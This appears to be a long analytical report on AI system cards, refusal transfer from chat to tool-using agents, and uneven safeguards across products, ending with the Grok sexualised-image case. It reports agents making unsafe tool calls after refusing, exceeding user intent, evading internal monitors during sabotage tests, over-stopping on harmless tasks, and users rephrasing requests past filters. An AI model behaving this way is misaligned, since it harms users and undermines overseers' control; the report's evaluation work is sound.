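Addenda can also spread information about one model across several documents. Someone who wants to know how safe GPT-6 Luna is has to read the main Astra card for the test methods, its first appendix for Luna's results, the GPT-5.6 card for Luna's safeguards, and an addendum about an update to Luna on 29 October. These documents still don't show how far the model can control its written reasoning, because OpenAI left Luna out of those tests. That ability matters because monitors read the reasoning for signs of trouble.

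Google often uses short model cards that refer readers to an older one. Google DeepMind's nine-page *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* for the model's architecture, training data, known limitations, acceptable uses, safety policies, and risks and mitigations. The card that Google DeepMind (2026) published in July for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for robots, refers to Gemini 3.5 Flash for the architecture.

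The Gemini 3.1 Pro card contains new test results. On automated tests of content safety, the model's scores differed from Gemini 3 Pro's by no more than a third of a percentage point. Google DeepMind also ran a full evaluation under its safety framework, mainly in Deep Think mode. The new model was better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro, but still below the level at which the framework calls for stronger measures. On RE-Bench, which scores models relative to human experts on AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27.

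Referring to an old card works well for facts that haven't changed, such as the training hardware, but less well for risks and mitigations. Google found that the model had become more capable in two risky areas, but doesn't explain in the card why the mitigations described for Gemini 3 Pro are still enough. Reused text can also introduce mistakes. One footnote compares the tone of the model's refusals with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the table above it lists Gemini 3.0 Pro as the comparison.

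### Missing and late cards

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions only through its API and did not publish a system card for them. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, reported that the models outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 could take in a million tokens (pieces of text) at once, up from 128,000, and OpenAI recommended it for building agents.

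An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate system card. On 14 May OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT and opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website that included GPT-4.1's results on harmful requests, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 added no new modality or way of interacting with the model and was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model.

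Heidecke gives a reasonable argument for skipping a new round of dangerous-capability tests. If o3 was the stronger model and OpenAI had tested it thoroughly, GPT-4.1 was unlikely to add much danger. But OpenAI released o3 and its card two days after GPT-4.1, so developers could not make that comparison on the day they got access. The argument also doesn't explain the delay in publishing ordinary safety results. A less intelligent model can still be easier to jailbreak, and developers needed those results to decide which filters to add. OpenAI didn't publish them until a month later, when the model reached ChatGPT.

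OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.1 launch post that it had gradually built many of the model's improvements into the latest version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was still called GPT-4o, so a user who looked up the original GPT-4o system card would have found tests of an earlier version.

Some system cards came out after the products they covered. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its card on 25 February. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April 2025, weeks after releasing the model. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the safety information in the six-page card "meager". Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a longer technical report once the final version of the model was fully available.

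Google publishes one detailed technical report per model family, after general release, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). This avoids a long report on a model that is still changing, but it also means that the first people to try a model have the least information about it.

A card can also leave out one version of a model. In March 2026 OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, although the company released both.

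### The AI Agent Index

Cards are much rarer for agents than for models. The February 2026 edition of the AI Agent Index, a project by researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other institutions, examined 30 prominent agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the team chose agents that were publicly available and easy to use, from developers with a market valuation of over $1 billion. For each agent, the team filled in 45 fields about abilities, transparency and safety, using public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025.

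Developers had published a card about the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Twenty-five agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had none from outside testers. The researchers judged that 13 agents had a frontier level of autonomy, but developers had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent for only four of those 13.

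Browser agents, which click, scroll and fill in forms on a user's behalf, had the most missing safety information. With many of them, the user only approves actions or watches. The team found no information for 64% of their safety fields, compared with 63% for agents that automate business tasks and 43% for chat agents. Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that many developers focus on the safety of the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent they build on it.

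The Index measures what companies publish, so it can't show how much testing they did. A developer might have tested its browser agent carefully and shared the results only with business customers. Publishing a card also doesn't make an agent safe. The 64% figure combines very different kinds of information, such as third-party testing, records of past incidents and whether the developer pays outsiders who report flaws. An agent whose developer doesn't pay for such reports is much less worrying than one that nobody has tested.

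The valuation rule excludes agents from small companies, which may have less money for testing. But almost all the agents outside China ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so some relevant evidence probably existed in those models' cards. The count of four also leaves out anything published after the data ended, such as OpenAI's appendix on dots, which came out nine months later.

### Do customers receive what the company tested?

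The version that a company tests often differs from the one that people use. These four cases show how.

| Card | What the company tested | What customers receive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | In many tests, the model without outside safeguards; in others, under-18 protections, monitors or the dots harness | The model with classifiers and monitoring; refusals vary by account |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Alignment of Mythos 5, with the result applied to Fable 5 | Fable 5 with extra safeguards, one of which switches to an Opus model |
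| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Content safety for text, several languages and images; dangerous capabilities mainly in Deep Think mode | A model that also accepts audio and video, through six channels |
| xAI: Grok 4 Fast | A near-final version | The released version; in the API, with fixed safety instructions and input filters |

OpenAI sensibly tests Astra without its outside safeguards to check that the model itself behaves acceptably. ChatGPT users have those safeguards, so they should be better protected than the scores suggest. But OpenAI left its under-18 protections on for the tests concerning teenagers, so those results may not hold in another company's app, where OpenAI may not know the user's age.

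OpenAI adjusts Astra's behaviour to the customer, so no single refusal rate describes the model. It applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk. The Next Web (2026) reported that vetted security teams would get a version that refuses fewer requests for defensive work, and that business customers get no access until an administrator turns it on. A company that builds a product on Astra therefore needs to know which type of account the published scores describe.

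Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but differ in the safeguards around it. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 behaved in misaligned ways, such as by deceiving users, and expected Fable 5 to be similar because of the shared model. That inference is sensible for tendencies the model learned in training, but it doesn't show how the finished product behaves, and Anthropic soon had reason to revise its description of that product.

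Two days after the launch, Anthropic updated the system card because it had changed Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced language models. When the new safeguard triggers, the product falls back to an Opus model, so the test results for Mythos 5 don't apply to the answer the customer gets. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, because it considered the footnote no longer relevant.

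Google's published safety scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro cover text and images but not audio or video. Google may have tested these too, since it lists only some of its internal evaluations, but a developer building a voice or video product has no published score to rely on. Google also distributes the model through its Gemini app, two developer services, its cloud platform, a coding tool and NotebookLM, but the card doesn't separate the scores by channel.

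Google's newer reports are more extensive. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, with sections on runtime safeguards, monitoring after launch, a trusted access programme, and how well the misuse safeguards cover cybersecurity and weapons risks. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card leaves that last subject to older documents.

OpenAI's November card covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, customers can use them in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and through the API. In the card's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI discloses that both models had become easier to jailbreak and that it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Readers therefore have to check whether a jailbreak score comes from before or after the adjustment.

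Cards also go out of date. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. The company also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. A customer comparing two cards may find different scores under the same model name.

### When earlier evidence is enough

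Not every release needs a full system card. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. If a company wrote that much about every small update, testers would spend their time repeating work and readers would struggle to find what had changed.

Companies can often reuse evidence about one model's dangerous capabilities when assessing another. OpenAI did not test GPT-6 Luna for Critical biological capabilities because the model scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. A model that struggles with the easier tests is unlikely to pass the harder ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a related argument, that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic also looked for new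 signs of misalignment in Opus 5 and reported none that concerned it.

A company that relies on an old system card for a new product should be able to show that the earlier tests covered a model at least as capable, under conditions at least as demanding, and with safeguards that the new product still has. It should also run at least a short test of refusals and honesty on the new model itself, because a weaker model is not always better behaved, as Luna's biology refusals show.

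OpenAI adopted part of this approach in its card for GPT-5.5 by testing the Pro version separately when the extra computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. That is a sound rule, although OpenAI decides what counts as material.

A new price for an unchanged model would pass this test easily. Dots would not have passed on the main Astra card alone, because nobody had measured what happens over a long series of tasks. GPT-4.1 would have passed on dangerous capabilities if OpenAI had shown its comparison of the model with o3, but the model still needed its own results on refusals and jailbreaks. OpenAI could have published the comparison and these results in a page or two on the day it opened the API.

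## Whether refusals learned in chat hold in agents and other modalities

Many of the safety scores in system cards come from text chats in which a tester sends a harmful request and a grader checks the reply. If the company later puts the model in a browser agent or a voice app, the model keeps its trained refusals. But it learned them mostly from text, so they may work less well when the harm is an action, such as a bank transfer, or appears only in a picture.

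### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Developers then train it on example conversations, including some where an assistant declines a harmful request. Later, people or other models grade its answers, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. Developers who want the model to refuse harmful requests give high grades to those refusals, but they also have to give low grades to refusals of harmless requests, or the model will refuse too much.

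Refusal training gives a model a tendency to respond in certain ways to situations like those in its training data, rather than a list of forbidden outcomes. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers overwhelmingly train and test refusals on text. A model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" may or may not show the same restraint when it takes actions.

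An agent acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a program and the values to give it. To change a student's grade in a school's system, for example, the model might name the grading tool, the student and the new grade. This looks very different from a reply in a conversation. An agent also splits a job into steps, and the harm may not be visible in any one of them. A user planning to stalk someone might ask an agent to look up that person's workplace and check a train timetable, both of which are usually innocent tasks.

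Refusals learned in chat may also fail to carry over to other modalities. A request in a photograph or recording produces different activity inside the model than the same request typed out, so it may not trigger the same refusal. If a language is rare in the training data, the model may have been trained on few refusals in it. When customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, they change the same weights that its refusals depend on.

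Refusals might fail to carry over for these reasons. But models also routinely apply what they learned in one setting to another, so only tests can show how much protection remains.

### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues gave five open-weight models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and versions in which the model had tools, such as one for placing trades or one for retrieving a patient's record. Each model received 384 matched sets of these versions. Twenty fixed rules, one per tool, determined whether a call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected data or lacked a required approval.

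Their main measure takes only the requests a model refused in chat and counts how often it made an unsafe call for the same request once it had tools. A model therefore can't score badly just because it refuses few requests. The last two columns of the table show how the result changed with the system prompt.

| Model | Refused in chat | Refused in chat but unsafe with tools | With a neutral system prompt | With safety reminders in the system prompt |
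|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen refused 289 of the 384 requests in chat, then made unsafe tool calls for about 150 of those 289. Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, yet Qwen's failure rate with tools was more than twice as high. Command R has the lowest failure rate partly because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe.

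Safety reminders helped all five models, though they helped Mistral only slightly. In a product built on an API, the model gets these reminders only if the customer thinks to include them.

The experiment's chat prompts did not mention tools, while the other prompts told the model to use particular ones, so the results combine the effect of having tools with the effect of different wording. A cleaner test would keep the wording the same and only add the tools. The rules also flagged 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs, too few to explain most of the gap. The newest of the five models dates from 2025, and the harness had no memory or planning, so the percentages don't transfer to the leading agents of late 2026.

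Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026) also compared chat with tool use and found the same mismatch. Gupta and colleagues based their design on that paper, and *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes its result as covering frontier models.

A model can refuse less often inside an agent without giving more harmful answers. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside agents built for scientific work. On its own, GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests, but inside an agent called DrugAgent it refused only 8.7%. The share of requests that produced a harmful answer also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. The study detected refusals by searching for key phrases, and an agent can fail to give a harmful answer without using any of them.

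The same study ran an automated attack on GPT-5.2 alone and inside another agent, CACTUS. Harmful success was 56% for the model alone and 36% in the agent, while refusals rose from 10% to 40%. The comparison used 50 requests and a single run, so the drop in harmful success amounts to ten requests. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that tools always weaken refusals. Both results also show why a test should count harmful actions or answers directly rather than infer them from refusals.

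### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can decline a request and carry it out in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* tested open-weight models that could search before they answered. In 33.6% of the cases where a model searched in response to a harmful request, it then wrote a genuine refusal. Someone who read only the reply would conclude that the safeguard had worked.

To look for an explanation, Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in their five models that differs between harmful and harmless chat requests, and measured how strongly it appeared when the models had tools. The pattern was weaker with tools in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker pattern was associated with unsafe tool calls. When one unsafe run and one safe run were picked at random, the unsafe run had the weaker pattern 76–86% of the time.

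The researchers then restored the signal to its chat level. This prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Boosting the signal further removed nearly all unsafe calls but also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the output. The lost signal is therefore only part of the explanation. The signal looks more useful for alerting a monitor to possible problems than for controlling an agent's actions.

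*Before Retrieval Begins* tests more directly whether written refusals carry over. Its researchers trained models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, then tested them on 296 harmful behaviours not included in the training. The share of harmful requests for which the model ran a search fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The models kept the harmless behaviour that the study tested.

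Text training can thus change what a model does with tools, sometimes substantially. But the researchers ran the training only once per model, and the same method gave inconclusive results in other models. They concluded that text training was not a reliable way to control tool use. A company that wants to rely on refusals learned in chat would have to check each model.

### Agents that operate a screen

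Researchers have tested how agents respond to harmful requests since at least 2024, when the AgentHarm benchmark was released. AgentHarm and *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, pair each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. As *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) explains, this prevents an agent from scoring as safe by refusing everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of SafeArena's harmful requests and Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused any, though both models are now old.

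*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested models as chatbots, as agents that operate a computer, and inside a more elaborate agent framework, using the same 52 malicious prompts each time. Models were significantly less safe in both agent settings. The chatbot tests used the models' chat interfaces, which can have their own instructions and filters, so part of the difference may come from those safeguards rather than from weaker trained refusals.

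The refusal rates that developers report also tend to be lower for web tasks. *Fara-7B* (2025) reports that Microsoft's small computer-use model of the same name refused 94.2% of harmful tasks in AgentHarm-Chat and 81.9% in a set of web tasks. OpenAI's computer-use-preview model refused 84.6% and 69.3%. The two sets contain different tasks, so the web set may just be harder. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another computer-use model, refused 3.8% and 5.4%, so it had almost no refusals to carry over.

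Sometimes the user's request is harmless and the danger appears only on the screen. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with tasks that each had a harmless version. Open-weight and flagship models carried out the harm in 70.9–91.6% of tasks without a thinking step and 17.5–51.9% with one. They completed 91.8–99.6% of the harmless versions, so they could do the work and were not refusing at random.

*SEAM* concludes that the agents had the relevant safety knowledge but did not put it together from what they saw. This fits the finding that thinking helped, since it gives a model a chance to connect one screen with another. But missing information was only part of the problem, because two specialised computer-use agents still carried out the harm in 71.6% and 50.7% of tasks when a sentence stated the safety information outright.

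A low harm rate can also be misleading. GPT-6.1 Sol, at a high reasoning setting, caused harm in only 0.2% of the tests, but in 93% of them it looped until it ran out of steps. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8–32.5% of harmless tasks. Both results would probably frustrate customers, and a company under pressure to make its agent more useful might remove some of the caution that produced them.

### How small failure rates grow over many steps

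An agent that fails rarely at each step can still fail often over a whole job. Suppose an office agent has a 1% chance, at each step, of doing something that it should have refused to do, such as opening a confidential file without permission. The job takes 50 steps. The chance of getting through one step safely is 0.99, so the chance of getting through all 50 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

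1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 1 − 0.605 = 0.395

The agent therefore has a 39.5% chance of at least one failure, compared with 1% for a chat with a single request at the same failure rate.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Real steps are often related. If all 50 involve the same kind of file, an agent that handles the first correctly will probably handle the rest correctly, and the total risk could stay close to 1%.

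The risk per step can also rise as the job gets longer. In OpenAI's test of dots, the share of runs with a moderate breach more than doubled when the number of intermediate tasks rose from five to ten. If every task had carried the same independent risk, the share would have less than doubled. The difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that related steps will keep the total risk down.

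Extra steps can make an agent harder to misuse, because it may have to complete all of them and one refusal can end the task. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found markedly higher refusal rates over full tasks than at the first step. A test that stops after the first response would therefore underestimate how often these agents refuse. However, a late refusal may come after some of the damage is done.

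Extra steps help only if the agent has some tendency to refuse. Four open models in the phone study, including UI-TARS-1.5-7B, never refused. Commercial agents refused mainly when the task was openly malicious, such as a personal attack or a threat, and rarely reacted when an ordinary-looking action hid the harmful purpose.

Repeated runs also affect how to read benchmark scores. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gave computer-use agents instructions that looked harmless and counted a task as attempted if the agent went ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs. Agent frameworks generally attempted about 95% or more of the tasks, regardless of the underlying model's safety training. Claude models attempted substantially fewer when they operated the computer without a framework.

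An agent that went ahead 63% of the time would reach 95% on this measure with three independent runs. The score therefore shows that the agents will usually attempt the task if someone tries a few times. It is weaker evidence of what happens on a single try, and an agent that attempts a task may not complete it.

### Images, speech and other languages

OpenAI tests refusals on images with prohibited requests that combine text and pictures. It reports that GPT-6 Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it apparently declined on hateful content by an amount that was not statistically significant. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna performed about as well as their predecessors, and both improved significantly on erotic content. This is good evidence that refusals for images are not getting worse from one generation to the next. The tests don't measure how much refusals weaken between text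 and images, because OpenAI uses different requests for the two. To measure that, a tester would have to give the model the same request twice, once in writing and once with the key part in a picture.

The injury scenario that Lee and colleagues tested shows why matched requests are useful for evaluating speech, since it revealed that medical advice was sometimes missing by voice. But a model could keep giving safety advice in speech while failing to refuse harmful requests, or the reverse, so a company that adds a voice mode needs to test both.

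An average score can hide poor results in one language. When OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks in July 2025, it described them as long conversations in multiple languages, representative of real use. Suppose that one language makes up 2% of such a test and the model fails a fifth of the requests in it. The overall score would drop by only 0.4 percentage points, although people who speak that language would have a much less safe product. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro separates multilingual tests from other text tests, but only a score for each language would show whether its speakers have weaker protection.

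### Customised copies and smaller versions

Customers usually fine-tune a model to do a narrow job well. The training examples might show it filling in thousands of insurance forms without ever declining, so nothing in them reinforces its refusals. Ansari's finding that further training by outsiders removes protections inside the model applies here. However, *Before Retrieval Begins* shows that fine-tuning can also strengthen refusals if the examples include them. Because the effect depends on the training data, a test of the original model is weak evidence of how a customised copy will behave.

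Specialised computer-use models may illustrate the danger. UI-TARS-1.5-7B refused almost nothing in the *Fara-7B* tests and nothing in the phone study. Neither result has a matching score from before the model's computer-use training, so it is unclear whether that training removed its refusals or it never had many.

Protection also varies among models that a company trains with similar methods. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 family on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. On the most severe biology prompts, Astra refused 98.2%, GPT-6 Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 10.3%, though OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement. If a developer switched from Astra to Luna to save money, the model would fail to refuse more than one in four of these attacks instead of about one in 55,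 not counting any safeguards outside the model.

### What developers report for chat and for agents

Chat refusals have improved. According to OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, the updated Sol responded safely 99.7% of the time in difficult conversations about nonviolent crime, compared with 93.4% for the older GPT-5.3 Instant. For violent crime, the figures were 95.9% and 90.1%.

Agents have not always improved alongside chat. OpenAI reported in its original card for GPT-5.6 that the models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. This is a different failure from obeying a harmful instruction, but a company that looked only at its chat scores would have missed it.

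OpenAI reports progress on both with Astra. Its agentic tests grade the actions a model takes as well as its final reply, and they include chats where the user has connected outside services. OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful requests to an agent, such as for help with fraud or planning a violent attack. It also found GPT-6 Sol generally better than its predecessor. These gains show that the agents are safer, but not how far the gap with chat has narrowed, because the chat and agentic tests use different conversations and Astra's chat results also held steady or improved.

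The gain is easier to measure for prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against an automated attacker. If that is right, the improvement came from training on a problem that agents face, and more refusal training in chat might not have produced it.

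OpenAI does not publish results on harmful agentic requests for every update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the 7 October update, covers difficult chat prompts, users under 18 and images, but not harmful requests to agents. It does report tests of some agent behaviour, such as whether the models respect warnings. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, covers both images and harmful agentic requests. A developer who wants to know how an agent built on the October versions of Sol or Luna handles harmful requests has to rely on the September results, which describe earlier versions of both models.

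## Filters, monitoring and access checks that differ between surfaces

Models sometimes comply with requests they were trained to refuse, so companies also add safeguards outside the model, such as filters, monitoring and access checks. If a company applies these safeguards to only some of its surfaces, people can use an unprotected surface to get output that is blocked on another.

### What sits outside the model

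The simplest of these safeguards is a written instruction. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that requires them to get the user's approval before certain actions, such as buying something. The company tested agents with and without this policy in simulated workplace software, using ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes. The table shows how often the agents caused any unintended harm and how often they made unauthorised transactions.

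| Model | Any harm, no policy | Any harm, with policy | Transactions, no policy | Transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for the GPT-5.6 models but made little difference to Astra, which was already much more careful. OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users. Developers who write their own agent's instructions need to include a similar policy, which matters more if they choose an older model.

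OpenAI's own products also share a standard prompt meant to stop models from misleading users, for example by reporting work they haven't done. OpenAI ran its deception tests without that prompt, so the results may be closer to what API customers see than what ChatGPT users see.

Filters are usually smaller models, called classifiers, that check one message at a time. Some read the main model's internal activity instead of the text. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to detect cyber abuse.

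OpenAI combines warning signs from several conversations, because a person considering violence or self-harm may not reveal it in any single message. When outside customers use its Astra model with tools, OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the task. However, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

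Age checks, identity checks and feature limits apply before anyone sends a request. A company might estimate a user's age from how they use the product, ask security researchers to prove who they work for, or remove image editing from free accounts.

### One request in two products

Suppose a 15-year-old asks an AI agent to buy weight-loss pills online. The agent could be part of ChatGPT, where OpenAI switches on every safeguard itself, or it could be a shopping assistant that a retailer has built on Astra through OpenAI's API.

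| Safeguard | In ChatGPT | In the retailer's assistant | Who must switch it on for the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | OpenAI uses the age it knows or predicts | Runs only if the retailer asks for or estimates ages | Retailer |
| Standing instructions | OpenAI's, with its confirmation policy | The retailer's | Retailer |
| Filters | OpenAI's | OpenAI's filters for API traffic, plus any the retailer adds | OpenAI for its own; retailer for the rest |
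| Trained refusals | Run, with stricter limits for teenagers | Run, but the model needs to know the user's age to apply the teenage limits | Retailer, by supplying the age |
| Monitoring of tool use | Runs; OpenAI may ask the user to review a paused action | Runs; a flagged task stops | OpenAI |
| Action against the account | OpenAI can restrict the teenager | OpenAI can restrict the retailer, which can restrict the teenager | Retailer, for the teenager |

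Most of the difference comes from the age check. Without information that the user is a teenager, the model will probably treat the request like an adult's. OpenAI can't easily check the ages of the retailer's customers, but a contract can require the retailer to do so.

The confirmation policy wouldn't help much in either product, because the agent would ask the teenager to confirm the purchase, and the teenager wants the pills. The tool monitor might not stop it either, since it flags actions that nobody authorised. Both safeguards protect users from an agent's mistakes, so the age check, the refusals and the filters have to handle a harmful request from the user.

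### Grok's image tools in January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Many of the images appeared on X, the social network xAI owns. xAI and X restricted some ways of accessing Grok's image tools but left others open.

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI operated the standalone Grok app and website, as well as the @Grok account, which replies when people tag it in posts on X. X Corp. provided the Grok tab, the chatbot inside X. X also had a button for editing pictures in other people's posts. App users had to press and hold an image to find it, but Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reported on 26 December that the button now appeared on X's website when someone moved the mouse over a picture.

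AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images that @Grok produced between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for any type of content. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal attire, most of them women, and that 2% of the whole sample showed people who appeared to be under 18. Grok complied with simple requests, so users did not need a jailbreak. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from the account over one day in early January. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026).

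xAI introduced its first restriction on 9 January, and X announced more on the evening of 14 January. TechSpot, Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* reported which routes these changes affected.

| Route | From 9 January | From 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from @Grok | Paying subscribers only | Still subscribers only, and nobody may edit real people into revealing clothing |
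| Edit button on X | Still free | Affected, if at all, only by a block in places where such images are illegal |
| Grok tab on X | Still free | Still free, with the same local block |
| Standalone app and website | Still free | Still free; X announced no change |

Journalists tested the new restrictions the next day. Matthews (2026), of the *Washington Times*, reported that free users could still change pictures with X's edit button. Gizmodo's staff could generate images through the Grok tab with a free account, and the standalone website made a sexualised picture of Elon Musk. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, told *WIRED* that the group could still produce photorealistic nudity on the website in ways that Grok on X did not allow. X had promised a block in Britain, but reporters at The Verge got around it on X itself, often just by rephrasing the request.

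AI Forensics found that by 13–14 January, fewer than 10% of @Grok's public images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. Most of this drop must have come before X's announcement on the evening of the 14th, so the subscription rule, or filters that X had not yet announced, may have caused it.

Nine Reuters reporters then gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, inventing scenarios in which the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The drop could be due to chance with so few requests, and Reuters could not establish the cause. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so companies can evidently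 build chatbots that decline them.

xAI answered Reuters' detailed questions only with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Musk had written on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In its 14 January announcement, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

Later tests found fewer images in public, but the problem continued. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how a male reporter at The Verge got Grok to remove clothing from pictures of himself. This worked for free in the app, through the chatbot on X and on the website, so the remaining failure wasn't confined to one surface.

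In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported dozens of sexualised images of real women posted on X over the previous month, far fewer than in January. Users had found indirect ways to ask for them. Experts told NBC that the app, the website and the Grok tab are difficult to study because people use them in private, so the fall in public images doesn't show whether private ones fell too. X replied that xAI used prompt filters, continuous monitoring of public use and frequent model updates. xAI had also argued in a Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. No filter catches everything, but that doesn't explain why Grok complied with requests that openly described a lack of consent.

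Canada's privacy regulator concluded on 11 June that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, it recommended that xAI suspend the tool on both X and the standalone product until the company showed that its safeguards worked. According to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), the companies disputed the findings and said they had removed illegal content and limited what users could do. A day later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a *WIRED* investigation that had found more sexualised deepfakes hosted on Grok. xAI removed the ones *WIRED* had identified.

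The edit button and the website, which remained open, were coverage gaps because people could post the images they made there on X, and the person in the photograph had not consented whichever route was used. There was still a reason to treat @Grok more strictly than the website. Its replies are public by default, so an image can spread across X at once, while a user of the website may keep it private. AI Forensics points out that X and xAI have the same owner, which should have made it easier for them to coordinate. Regulation was harder to coordinate because Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, could investigate X but not xAI's standalone service.

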